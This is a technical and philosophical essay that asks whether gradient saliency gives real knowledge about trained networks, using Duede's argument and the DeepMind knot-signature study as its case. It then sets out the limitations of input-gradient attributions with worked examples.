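# Gradient saliency: does it add knowledge about a trained network, or only save computation?

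## The question and the terms it needs

Gradient saliency is a method for ranking the inputs of a trained neural network by how strongly the network's output, or its error, responds to a small change in each one. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the network's score for a given category. The same calculation works on any input made of numbers, and scientists have since used it on DNA sequences and tables of measurements.

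People dispute whether such a ranking gives them knowledge about a network that they would otherwise lack, or is only a shortcut to a list of useful inputs that a slower method would also have produced. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022, published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2023), Duede defends the shortcut view for one case, a 2021 study by Alex Davies and colleagues. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometric measurements, and used gradient saliency to single out three of those measurements. Mathematicians used the three to form a conjecture, repaired it after finding counterexamples, and proved the repaired version.

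Duede's argument about saliency is one paragraph long and depends on a few terms from machine learning and the philosophy of science.

### Networks, loss and two kinds of derivative

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns an output, which may be a predicted quantity or a set of scores for different categories. To compute the output, the network multiplies and adds, using many adjustable numbers called weights.

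Training sets the weights using examples with known correct answers and a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. The training program computes the loss on some examples, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. In Duede's notation, some unknown function *f* generated the data, and training searches for a function *f̂* that approximates it. Researchers then test *f̂* on examples held back from training. High accuracy on these examples gives inductive grounds, meaning grounds from past success, for expecting *f̂* to predict accurately on similar data.

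To determine which way to change a weight, the program needs a derivative, which is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. Nerrise's slides for a Stanford course, *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (2026), give the usual approximation: add a small amount *h* to *x*, then divide the resulting change in *f*(*x*) by *h*. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each variable. In training, the variables are the weights. Gradient saliency instead uses the derivatives with respect to the features and keeps the trained weights fixed.

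A toy example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a very small model predicts a taxi fare in euros from two features, the distance *x*₁ in kilometres and the waiting time *x*₂ in minutes:

predicted fare = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 0.5.

For a ride of 1 kilometre with 4 minutes of waiting, the model predicts 3 + 2 = 5 euros. The true fare was 4 euros. If the loss is the square of the error, it equals 1, and its derivative with respect to the prediction is 2 × (5 − 4) = 2. The other derivatives follow by multiplication.

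| Variable | Current value | Derivative of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on distance, *w*₁ | 3 | 2 × *x*₁ = 2 |
| Weight on waiting time, *w*₂ | 0.5 | 2 × *x*₂ = 8 |
| Distance, *x*₁ | 1 | 2 × *w*₁ = 6 |
| Waiting time, *x*₂ | 4 | 2 × *w*₂ = 1 |

The upper two rows are used for training. If the program subtracts a hundredth of each derivative from the corresponding weight, the weights become 2.98 and 0.42, the prediction drops to 4.66 euros, and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.44. The weight on waiting time changes more because this ride included a lot of waiting.

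Gradient saliency uses the lower two rows and ranks distance first. With the original weights, lengthening the ride from 1 to 1.01 kilometres raises the loss from 1 to 1.0609, an increase roughly six times the change in distance. Lengthening the wait by 0.01 minutes raises the loss by only about 0.01. These comparisons measure the sensitivity of one fitted model without changing it.

One ride is a thin basis for a ranking, so researchers often average. The saliency score that Duede gives in a footnote is

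*r*ᵢ = (1/|*X*|) Σ |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ|,

where *L* is the loss, *x*ᵢ is one feature, and the sum runs over all the training examples in the set *X*. The vertical bars around the derivative, which discard its sign, do necessary work. Take a second ride of 2 kilometres with 2 minutes of waiting, for which the model predicts 7 euros and the true fare was 8. The derivatives for distance and waiting time are now −6 and −1. A plain average over the two rides would be zero for both features. With the signs removed, the scores are 6 and 1. (The loss in Duede's footnote is cross-entropy, which suits a choice among categories: it grows as the network assigns a lower probability to the correct one.)

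Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the network's score for a category, rather than the loss, one image at a time. They introduced the idea with a model like the taxi formula. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the pixels can be ranked by the sizes of their weights. A deep network passes its sums through many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so it has no single weight per pixel. The derivative takes the weight's place, and it can differ from one input to the next. For example, if the taxi formula added an extra 2 euros for every minute of waiting beyond the fifth, the derivative of the fare with respect to waiting time would be 0.5 after 4 minutes and 2.5 after 6.

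### Opacity

Anyone who can multiply can explain why the taxi model predicted 5 euros. Duede grants that a network with a billion weights is just as transparent in one sense, since we can inspect every weight and a computer can carry out every step. But people generally cannot translate the weights into statements about fares, knots or tumours, a condition philosophers call opacity.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) gives the standard definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Duede's definition is close to essential opacity. He counts a process as opaque when it is impossible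 for a scientist to know everything relevant to licensing claims based on it.

Which elements are relevant is not fixed. Humphreys remarks that one reader of a mathematical proof may regard a step as an essential part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to state. This looseness matters because Duede also uses the phrase "epistemically relevant" in his verdict on saliency.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, treats transparency as the reverse of opacity and divides it into three levels:

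- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Creel's example is a balloon-borne telescope whose stored data cosmic rays can corrupt, an error that nobody could find by studying the algorithm or the code.

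A person can have any one of these without the others. Creel says that people understand the procedure used to train a deep network and could, with patience, trace each unit's response to a new image. But they do not know how the learned procedure arrives at its classifications, so functional transparency is missing. Duede adds that structural transparency is missing, because nobody can say how the weights carry out an algorithm that nobody has identified.

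Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, divides functional opacity into two kinds. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspecting it, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. Gradient saliency bears on inference-opacity, since it relates an output to the features of the input. Søgaard also argues that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque. His example is a simple statistical classifier in which every number has a plain meaning as a probability. If the classifier has millions of these numbers, people can no longer say why it decides as it does, even though they could explain any one of them.

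Creel thinks people are right to want transparency, for two main reasons. First, some leading accounts of scientific explanation require knowledge of a system's parts and their causal relations, which inputs and outputs alone do not supply. Second, transparency helps people catch artifacts, her term for results that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted. Duede holds, surprisingly given these reasons, that opacity is often irrelevant to whether a scientific claim is justified, even when scientists reached the claim using an opaque network.

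### Discovery and justification

The thesis rests on a distinction Reichenbach (1938) drew in *Experience and Prediction* between the context of discovery, which is how a thinker finds a theorem, and the context of justification, which is how the thinker presents it to the public. Actual thinking is vague and skips steps, while a published proof sets the steps out in an order that others can check. Reichenbach left the study of actual thinking to psychology.

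Reichenbach's version is a little more demanding than the common one. Richardson points out in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* that Reichenbach said the theory of knowledge is concerned with *constructing* the context of justification, because even a published paper falls short of a fully logical reconstruction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, most later philosophers have simply distinguished conceiving a theory from determining how well the evidence supports it. These two activities can overlap, since a scientist can test one part of an idea while still working out the rest.

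Duede uses the simpler version. He mentions that some philosophers separate having an idea from deciding to pursue it, but he keeps both within the context of discovery. He holds that, in this context, a network's output can give scientists a reason to investigate one hypothesis before another. An accurate network provides only inductive evidence that some relation exists. A mathematician would not accept this as proof, but it may be enough to decide what to work on next.

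He describes the procedure in five steps. Scientists suppose that two things are connected, assemble data that would show the connection, train a network on the data, examine how the network behaves, and use what they find to formulate and refine a hypothesis. They then justify the hypothesis by means other than those that produced it. He thinks opacity is a problem mainly when people skip this justification and treat the network's output as the finding itself, as a doctor does when acting on a diagnosis from a network that nobody can explain.

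### Duede's argument about saliency

The knot study is Duede's first illustration, but its use of gradient saliency is awkward for his argument. Besides noting that their network was accurate, the researchers computed which features its loss was most sensitive to, and they based their conjecture on the result. A critic can therefore object that saliency was an interpretive step. If the researchers had to interpret the network before they could make progress, its opacity did matter, and the case shows that reducing opacity is valuable, not that leaving it in place is harmless.

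Duede calls this objection "well taken" and answers it with four claims:

1. The features were transparent to begin with.
2. A combinatorial search could have found the same features.
3. Saliency therefore added nothing of epistemic relevance.
4. Saliency is not required for justification.

In the opening claim, transparency is a property of the inputs, not the network. Duede explains in a footnote that people know all the inputs and their values and can interpret them. Kilometres and minutes mean the same thing whatever the taxi model does with them, and the geometric measurements of a knot had settled definitions long before anyone trained a network on them. Ranking such quantities assigns no meaning to anything inside the network. Duede calls the input layer "necessarily" transparent, which is a stronger claim than saying that the mathematicians who used these particular inputs were familiar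 with them.

Duede uses the term combinatorial search to mean going through the inputs repeatedly to find the most predictive ones. He does not spell out the procedure. One version would train a separate model on each possible subset of the features and compare their accuracy. The taxi example has only three subsets: distance, waiting time, and both together. The number roughly doubles with every added feature, but Duede's point concerns whether the search was possible, not how much computation it would take. If the search would have led to the same features, then saliency's contribution was what he calls "computational expediency".

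Duede's third claim is his conclusion from this, that saliency added nothing of epistemic relevance *that would not have been possible without it*. The short form above leaves out the italicized qualification. Duede can accept that the mathematicians learned which features to look at by computing gradients, but he denies that they needed gradients to learn it.

Duede's remaining claim concerns the theorem's justification rather than the search. The proof does not mention the network, its accuracy or the saliency scores, and a reader can check it without them. This would hold even if no search could have replaced the gradient, because a conjecture's justification depends on its proof, however mathematicians reached the conjecture. Duede can therefore be right about justification even if he is wrong about the search, but his grounds would then no longer support the verdict that saliency was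 merely expedient.

His second example has no comparable step. Geophysicists trained a network to predict where an earthquake's aftershocks would fall, then compared its predictions with known physical quantities until they found three that accounted for nearly all of the variation.

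## How saliency was used to find a theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a piece of string with its ends glued together. Two knots count as the same if pulling the string, without cutting it, can turn one into the other. To tell knots apart, mathematicians compute invariants, which are quantities that don't change when the string is pulled. Two knots with different values of an invariant are therefore different.

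Invariants come from branches of mathematics that often have little to do with one another. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021), the study that Duede discusses, describes an attempt to connect two of these branches. Researchers at DeepMind worked with mathematicians, including the Oxford knot theorists András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, to test the guess that a knot's geometry would predict its algebraic invariants.

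### The signature and the geometry

They settled on the signature, usually written σ, as the algebraic invariant. To compute it, one takes a surface whose edge is the knot and records in a matrix *V* how loops on that surface wind around each other. *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants* (2025) defines σ as the signature of the matrix *V* + *V*ᵀ, which is the number of its positive eigenvalues minus the number of its negative ones. For a knot, σ is always even. Topologists care about it partly because it limits how simple a surface in four-dimensional space can be if the knot is its edge.

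The geometric invariants describe the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has a hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Each of these knots has only one such geometry, so any length or volume measured in it is an invariant. Davies and colleagues left out knots without a hyperbolic geometry.

The theorem depends on three of the geometric invariants, which describe a tube around the knot, thickened until it touches itself. The region inside the tube is called the cusp. The tube's surface is flat in the hyperbolic geometry, so it can be cut open and laid out as a parallelogram. One side, the longitudinal translation λ, corresponds to a trip once along the knot, and the other, the meridional translation μ, to a trip once around the tube. If λ lies along the horizontal axis, it is a positive number, while μ has a real part, which measures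 how far the parallelogram leans, and an imaginary part, which measures its height. For the stevedore knot, which has six crossings, λ is about 3.93, the real part of μ is about 0.72 and the imaginary part is about 1.02.

Nothing in the existing theory suggested that these numbers had much to do with the signature. According to *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (2024), the eventual theorem surprised some topologists because the two kinds of invariant seemed to be different in character.

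### The data and the network

The team tried other things before the signature. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Becomes a Mathematical Collaborator* reports that the early models turned up many patterns between invariants, and quotes Lackenby as saying that quite a few "were either known or were known not to be true". The signature was practical to work with because it is well understood, easy to compute even for large knots, and simple to predict, since it is a whole number.

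The team used a program called SnapPy to compute the invariants for two collections of knots. One was a census of all knots with up to 16 crossings, about 1.7 million of them. The other was a set of about a million knots from random diagrams with 80 crossings. Random generation can produce the same knot twice, so they discarded any knot whose invariants all matched those of an earlier one. SnapPy failed to compute the injectivity radius, a geometric invariant that became important later, for between 2.8% and 7.8% of knots, depending on the collection.

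Accounts differ on how many features the network received. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, counts about 12 and notes that the published paper gives two slightly different lists. Quanta Magazine reports 30. The encoding may explain part of the gap, because the team entered each complex number as two features and each categorical invariant as several.

The network was an ordinary one, with three hidden layers of 300 units each. It treated each value of the signature as a separate category and used cross-entropy as the loss. Davies and colleagues say they chose reasonable settings in advance and did not need to tune them. Training took at most several hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

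On knots held back from training, the network predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It was never off by more than 2, which is the gap between neighboring values because the signature is always even. The team took this as strong evidence of a relation between the geometry and the signature. They noted that if the network had failed, a relation might still have existed that was too complicated for it to learn. They also limited any conclusion to the distribution from which they had drawn the knots, a restriction that later proved important.

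### From the saliency scores to the natural slope

The network was right 78% of the time but did not provide a formula, so the team used saliency to find out which features mattered. They used the score that Duede repeats in his footnote, which here is the average of |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ| over all the knots in the dataset. Before training, they had rescaled every feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its variance. A categorical invariant occupied several inputs, so they reported the largest score among those inputs.

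Less technical accounts describe something slightly different. Quanta Magazine describes the researchers changing each input a little, one at a time, and watching the result. *Guiding Intuition with Saliency Analysis*, a set of lecture slides (Wagner, 2023), also explains the method as wiggling the coordinates one by one. This is a fair picture of what a derivative measures, but taken literally, it describes a feature search that needs no derivatives, while the published formula uses them.

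Three features, all describing the cusp, had high scores: the real part of μ, the imaginary part of μ, and λ. To check that the ranking did not depend on one training run, the team trained the network ten times, each with a different random starting point and split between training and test knots, and drew 95% confidence intervals around the scores.

Those ten runs all used the same kind of network. *KAN* (2024) describes a later analysis of the same problem using a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, in which training adjusts the shapes of simple functions on the connections between units. The meridional translation was again the most important feature, but its real part ranked first, whereas *KAN* interprets the original scores as ranking the imaginary part first. The two analyses therefore agreed more on which features mattered than on their order.

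High scores show that the trained network is sensitive to these features, but the features may not be enough to predict the signature, since a network can also use many weaker ones. The team therefore trained a new network on the three features alone, and it performed as well as the original.

The mathematicians still had to work out how the three numbers combine. In the paper that contains the proof, Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, say that machine learning had shown them an unexpected nonlinear relationship between the signature and the real part of μ. They include a plot of one against the other, with the points coloured by λ, and say that this relationship led them to define a new invariant, the natural slope:

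slope(*K*) = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|².

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. If you start at a point on the side μ and walk across the surface of the tube at a right angle to that side, you return to μ after travelling one longitude minus some number *s* of meridians. This number *s* is the slope. In a rectangle you return to the point where you started, so *s* is zero. The path λ − *s*μ is perpendicular to μ, so dividing it by μ gives a purely imaginary number. Its real part, Re(λ/μ) − *s*, is therefore zero, which gives the formula *s* = Re(λ/μ).

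DeepMind (2021) says that attribution techniques, the general name for methods such as saliency, guided Lackenby to the natural slope. These techniques did point to the quantities used to define the slope, but the scores contain no information about dividing one number by another. People who looked at plots and knew what the parallelogram meant worked out how to combine the quantities.

When the team plotted the signature against the slope, the points lay close to a straight line, with the signature at roughly half the slope. A linear model with the slope as its only feature reached 78% accuracy, the same as the network with all the features. Davies and colleagues conclude that the slope captures all the information about the signature that the network had extracted. Equal accuracy doesn't quite establish this, because two models can each be right about 78% of the knots without being right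 about the same ones. *Singularity Formation* (2026) reports a higher accuracy, 81.6%, for a Kolmogorov–Arnold network with 17 geometric features, all of which pass through a single intermediate unit. That design fits the idea that one quantity combining the features accounts for most of the predictive accuracy.

### A conjecture and the knots that broke it

The values for individual knots in the proof paper show how close the agreement is, and that it is not exact.

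| Knot | Natural slope | Twice the signature | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot (6₁) | 1.83 | 0 | 1.83 |
| 12a52 | −18.61 | −16 | 2.61 |
| (−2, 3, 7)-pretzel knot | −18.22 | −16 | 2.22 |

A theorem therefore needed a limit on the gap. The mathematicians first conjectured that the volume supplies one: there are constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot *K*,

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ · vol(*K*) + *c*₂.

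Several large datasets from different distributions supported this. The mathematicians still tried to disprove it, using knots that random sampling would rarely produce. They started with braids, which are bundles of strands that cross over one another, and used four, five or six strands in each. They twisted two neighbouring strands around each other three to ten times in either direction, then moved to another pair, and repeated the whole pattern up to ten times. They then joined the ends to make closed loops. This gave them 35,870 knots, some of which were counterexamples.

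The proof paper explains why the conjecture is false. If three strands of a knot run in the same direction through a loop and are given *q* full twists, the slope stays within a fixed distance of −9*q* as *q* grows, while twice the signature stays within a fixed distance of −8*q*. With 100 twists the two numbers are about −900 and −800, and the gap between them grows without limit as more twists are added. But the volume always stays below that of the space left after removing both the original knot and the loop, so no choice of constants can make the conjecture hold for all of these knots.

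If the loop instead surrounds two strands running in the same direction, both the slope and twice the signature stay near −4*q*, so the gap between them remains bounded. In general, the gap grows when the loop's linking number with the knot is odd. This number counts the strands passing through the loop, with strands in opposite directions cancelling.

### How the injectivity radius entered the proof

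Heavy twisting does leave a trace in the geometry: the loop around the twisted strands becomes very short. The injectivity radius detects this. At any point of a space, it is the radius of the largest ball that one can inflate there before the ball runs into itself, and a short closed curve nearby keeps it small. For a knot, inj(*K*) is the smallest such radius outside the cusp. The repaired statement, now a theorem, is that there is a constant *c* such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

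|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³.

The right-hand side grows as the injectivity radius shrinks, which allows for the large gaps in heavily twisted knots. In practice the radius is rarely very small. The largest ratio in the team's data means that *c* must be at least 0.23392, and they suggest that 0.3 may be enough.

The proof relies on finding a suitable surface. Gordon and Litherland showed in 1978 that you can compute a knot's signature from any surface whose edge is the knot, including one-sided surfaces like a Möbius strip. Their formula adds two terms. One is half of a whole number *n*, which describes how the edge of the surface winds around the tube. The other is the signature of a matrix whose size depends on how complicated the surface is, and a matrix's signature cannot be larger than its size. So if the surface is simple and *n* is close to the natural slope,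 twice the knot's signature must also be close to the slope.

In the proof paper, Davies and colleagues construct such a surface, with *n* equal to the even number nearest the slope. They first place as many points as will fit in the space outside the tube, keeping them at least a fixed fraction of the injectivity radius apart. They then divide the space into cells, each containing everything closest to one of the points, and use the cells to cut the space into tetrahedra. Because of the spacing, small balls around the points do not overlap, and each ball has a volume of roughly inj(*K*)³. The number of points is therefore at most a constant times vol(*K*)/inj(*K*)³, and so is the number of tetrahedra. This bound limits how complicated the surface can be and gives the right-hand side of the theorem.

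They also prove a version without the injectivity radius. It starts from half the slope and adds a correction for each very short geodesic (a closed curve that is locally as short as possible) that links the knot an odd number of times. The result differs from the signature by at most a constant times the volume. The corrections account for the same odd-numbered twisting that made the first conjecture false.

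Saliency may have helped with these repairs. In the earlier paper, Davies and colleagues describe the injectivity radius as one of the next most salient invariants after the cusp measurements, and the short geodesics as another of the most salient features. Quanta Magazine instead credits the mathematicians' intuition, built up over years of similar problems, with realising that the formula needed the injectivity radius, although it adds that the model's output made this step possible. The two accounts are compatible, because a feature can rank high in saliency and still occur to a geometer for other reasons. Neither account establishes whether Juhász and Lackenby would have tried the injectivity radius without the saliency ranking.

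The theorem also gives a lower limit on the complexity of surfaces in four dimensions from hyperbolic measurements alone, when combined with the known link between the signature and such surfaces. The proof paper describes this as apparently the first result of its kind.

### Which steps used the network and which used saliency

Oxford Mathematics says this progress would have been difficult without machine learning because there are so many knot invariants, while Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough. Davis also breaks the project into eleven steps and finds that only a few of them used machine learning. The table below divides the project similarly and separates the network from the saliency scores.

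| Step | Trained network | Saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the signature as the target | Earlier models had suggested other patterns | No |
| Computing the invariants with SnapPy | No | No |
| Predicting the signature from all the features | Yes | No |
| Ranking the features | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting the signature from three features | Yes, a new one | Only to choose the three |
| Defining the natural slope | No | Only to choose its ingredients |
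| Fitting a linear model to the slope | No | No |
| Stating the first conjecture, with the volume | No | No |
| Building braids and finding counterexamples | No | No |
| Adding the injectivity radius and short geodesics | No | Possibly, since both had high scores |
| Proving the corrected statements | No | No |

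## What an input gradient measures

The knot team used saliency scores to choose three measurements from a longer list. A derivative with respect to a feature measures something narrower than the word "importance" suggests, which affects how far these scores can support such a choice.

### A straight-line approximation

A trained network is a function *f* of its features. If each feature *x*ᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ, calculus gives an estimate of the new output:

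*f*(*x* + δ) ≈ *f*(*x*) + ∇*f* · δ = *f*(*x*) + Σ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ) δᵢ.

The right-hand side is a linear model like the taxi formula, with the derivatives as its weights, so near any one input a derivative can be treated as a weight. Simonyan and colleagues add that the pixels with the largest derivatives need to change least to affect the score most.

The natural slope makes a good test case because its formula is known. Suppose a network had learned it exactly. With μ = *a* + i*b* and λ real, the slope is λ*a*/(*a*² + *b*²), and its derivatives are

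- with respect to λ: *a*/(*a*² + *b*²)
- with respect to *a*: λ(*b*² − *a*²)/(*a*² + *b*²)²
- with respect to *b*: −2λ*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²)².

For a hypothetical knot with λ = 10, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the slope is 2, and its derivatives with respect to λ, *a* and *b* are 0.2, 1.2 and −1.6. In absolute value, the derivative for *b* is the largest and the one for λ is the smallest.

These numbers are accurate only for small changes. If *a* rises from 1 to 1.1, the approximation gives a slope of 2.12, and the true value is 2.11. If *a* rises to 4, the approximation gives 5.6, but the true slope is 2, the same as at *a* = 1. The slope rises until *a* equals *b* and then falls, which cannot be determined from the derivative at *a* = 1 alone.

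There are only countably many knots, so even a slight change to λ with μ held fixed almost always produces three numbers that belong to no knot. The derivative describes how the fitted function behaves around a knot, including at points where there is no correct output.

### Units and scaling

A derivative is the change in output per unit of the feature, so its size depends on the unit. In the taxi model, the weight on distance is 3 euros per kilometre, or 0.003 euros per metre. Recording distance in metres would move it from first to last in the ranking without changing any predicted fare.

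The cusp measurements are all lengths on the same tube, but they vary by very different amounts. λ is about 3.9 for the stevedore knot and 27.7 for the knot 12a52, while Davies and colleagues note that the length of μ lies between 1 and 6 for every hyperbolic knot. One unit is therefore a small change in λ and a large one in *a*. If λ typically varied by 8 across a dataset and *a* and *b* by 0.5 (invented figures), a typical variation would change the slope by 1.6 for λ, 0.6 for *a* and 0.8 for *b*, moving λ from last place to first.

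Rescaling the features before training is meant to remove this dependence on units. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation does so, because the derivative then measures the change in output per standard deviation. Davies and colleagues write that they divided by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, though they may have meant the standard deviation. Dividing by the variance would leave the score dependent on the unit. If someone recorded a feature in units ten times smaller, its variance would be a hundred times larger, and its score, for the same function, would be ten times larger.

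A feature that occupies several inputs also needs a rule for combining their scores. The knot team kept the largest score among the inputs for a categorical invariant. *An Upper Bound on the Critical Volume* (2022), which reuses the knot study's formula on a problem in geometry, averages the scores. If one input out of ten has a high score and the rest are near zero, the largest score is about ten times the average.

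### Where the derivative is zero

When *a* equals *b*, the slope is at a peak, so its derivative with respect to *a* is zero. With λ = 10 and *a* = *b* = 2, the slope is 2.5, and a saliency score for this knot alone would rank *a* last. Yet changing *a* to 0 lowers the slope to 0, and changing it to −2 lowers the slope to −2.5.

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues describe the same difficulty with three clusters of points in a row, the middle one in a different category from the other two. At the centre of the middle cluster the gradient is zero, although moving left or right changes the category. They suggest using second derivatives there, which measure how the function curves. For the slope at *a* = *b* = 2, the second derivative with respect to *a* is about −0.6, so *a* would show up again, but without a preferred direction.

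Second derivatives don't help where the function is completely flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example built from a ReLU, a network component that replaces negative numbers with zero. The function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 every derivative is zero, even though changing *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

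### What averaging repairs and what it discards

The knot study averaged over a whole dataset, so isolated zeros have little effect on its scores. A knot with *a* exactly equal to *b* contributes nothing to the score for *a*, but in most knots the two differ. Averaging would not help if the network were flat around nearly every knot.

The absolute values stop derivatives of opposite sign from cancelling, as with the two taxi rides. The table gives the derivatives of the slope formula for the stevedore knot and 12a52, calculated from Davies and colleagues' values of λ and μ.

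| | λ | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 0.47 | 0.83 | −2.39 |
| 12a52 | −0.67 | −10.48 | 10.01 |
| Average with signs | −0.10 | −4.83 | 3.81 |
| Average without signs | 0.57 | 5.65 | 6.20 |

Averaging the derivatives with their signs almost eliminates λ's score. The effect is stronger for a knot paired with its mirror image. Reflecting a knot reverses the sign of *a* and leaves λ and *b* unchanged, so the mirror image of the invented knot has derivatives −0.2, 1.2 and 1.6. The signed averages over the pair are 0, 1.2 and 0, as though only *a* mattered.

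Dropping the signs hides whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Baehrens and colleagues separated one species of iris from two others and found that petal size was the main difference from both, but one of the two had smaller petals and the other had larger ones. An average of absolute values would show that petal size matters, but not that the two species differ from the first in opposite directions.

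Averaging also hides where a feature matters. The same researchers trained a model to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations. A group of atoms called an epoxide generally raised the predicted probability, but in almost all the steroids that contained one, the derivative was slightly negative. Chemists already knew that steroids are an exception, and a single score for the whole dataset could not have shown this.

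Saliency scores also don't show how features interact. Take two features that are each either 1 or −1. For the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂, both derivatives are 1. For the product *x*₁*x*₂, each feature's derivative is the value of the other, so its absolute value, which is the score, is also 1. This is why the knot scores could not show how to combine λ and μ.

### The gradient of the output and the gradient of the loss

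The derivatives discussed so far have been of an output. Davies and colleagues also describe saliency as the derivative of an output in their main text, but their formula uses the derivative of the loss.

In the taxi model, the derivative of the prediction with respect to a feature is that feature's weight, and the derivative of the squared error is the same weight multiplied by twice the error. Within one ride, this multiplier is the same for every feature, so the features keep their order by gradient size. Across rides, the gradients now scale with the size of the error, and a ride with a perfect prediction has a gradient of zero.

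A network that chooses among categories works similarly. Its last layer computes a score *z*ₖ, called a logit, for each category *k*. A step called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, *p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ)/Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct category *c*, which works out as

*L* = −*z*_c + ln Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The derivative of this with respect to *z*ₖ is *p*ₖ − *y*ₖ, where *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. The chain rule then gives the derivative for a feature:

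∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ = Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ) · ∂*z*ₖ/∂*x*ᵢ.

The gradient of the loss thus multiplies each logit's sensitivity by the error in that category's probability. Suppose there are two categories, and raising a feature by one unit raises the correct logit by 3 and lowers the other by 1. The derivative of the loss is then −4(1 − *p*_c). If the network gives the correct category a probability of 0.99, the derivative is −0.04. At a probability of 0.3, the derivative is −2.8, seventy times as large, although the logits are equally sensitive in both cases.

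These multipliers can dominate an average. Suppose a network with the logit sensitivities just described classifies 100 knots. If it gets 78 right, each with a probability of 0.99, and gets 22 wrong, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.3, the 22 wrong answers supply about 95% of the saliency score. The real network probably gave its right answers lower probabilities, which would spread the total more evenly, but the formula still gives more weight to doubtful and mistaken cases.

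This makes Duede's description of the scores hard to accept. He writes that the method isolates each input's "contribution to accuracy", and that the three cusp measurements were the ones "most responsible" for it. A feature's contribution to accuracy is the difference between the accuracy with the feature and the accuracy without it. The loss gradient instead measures how fast the error changes when a feature changes slightly and the network stays fixed.

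Saliency can understate or overstate how much a feature contributes to accuracy. A network that was right about every knot with near-certainty would have a loss gradient close to zero for every feature, so no feature would appear to contribute to its perfect accuracy. Now suppose the taxi model had picked up a coincidence in its training data and added 2 euros for each unit of the last digit of the licence plate. That digit would have a larger saliency score than waiting time, but removing it would improve predictions for new rides. A network can also be sensitive to both copies of a duplicated feature when either copy alone would be enough. The knot team's evidence about accuracy came from training a second network on only the three measurements.

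Baehrens and colleagues say their notion of explanation concerns only the label that the algorithm assigns, not prediction error, so it applies equally when the algorithm is wrong. Unlike a loss gradient, their explanation can also be calculated for a new case whose correct label is unknown.

Differentiating the loss does, however, have an advantage over differentiating a logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same quantity to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this quantity can be any function of the input. If someone adds 100 times one pixel's brightness to every logit, the network's predictions, its confidence, the loss and the loss gradient all stay the same, but the gradient of any single logit now ranks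 that pixel far above the others. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same argument for differentiating the probabilities instead of the logits. Such a change would not affect the knot study's scores, but it would affect those of Simonyan and colleagues, who differentiated the logits.

This makes it a little puzzling that logit gradients so often pick out sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit can also roughly measure how typical an image is of its category, in which case the gradient points towards more typical images. To test this, they trained image classifiers with an extra term that pushes the logits towards the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and did better on their tests of explanation, but classification accuracy fell from 78% to about 72% in the version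 they describe first. If they are right, some of what looks like an explanation of a decision is information about the data.

### The same function has the same gradient

One can calculate the slope by multiplying λ by *a* and dividing by *a*² + *b*², or by dividing the complex number λ by μ and keeping the real part. At λ = 10, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, both procedures have derivatives of 0.2, 1.2 and −1.6 with respect to λ, *a* and *b*. The derivatives must match because a derivative is a property of a function, and both procedures compute the same function.

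Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance, and they require it of any method that divides credit among features. If two networks give equal outputs for all inputs, the method should assign them equal scores, even if their layers and weights differ. Gradients satisfy this automatically. The computer calculates them by working backwards through every layer, but the chain rule combines the intermediate steps into one number per feature, so the result doesn't describe the layers. Anyone able to run the network could estimate the same numbers without seeing the weights, by changing each feature slightly and recording the output.

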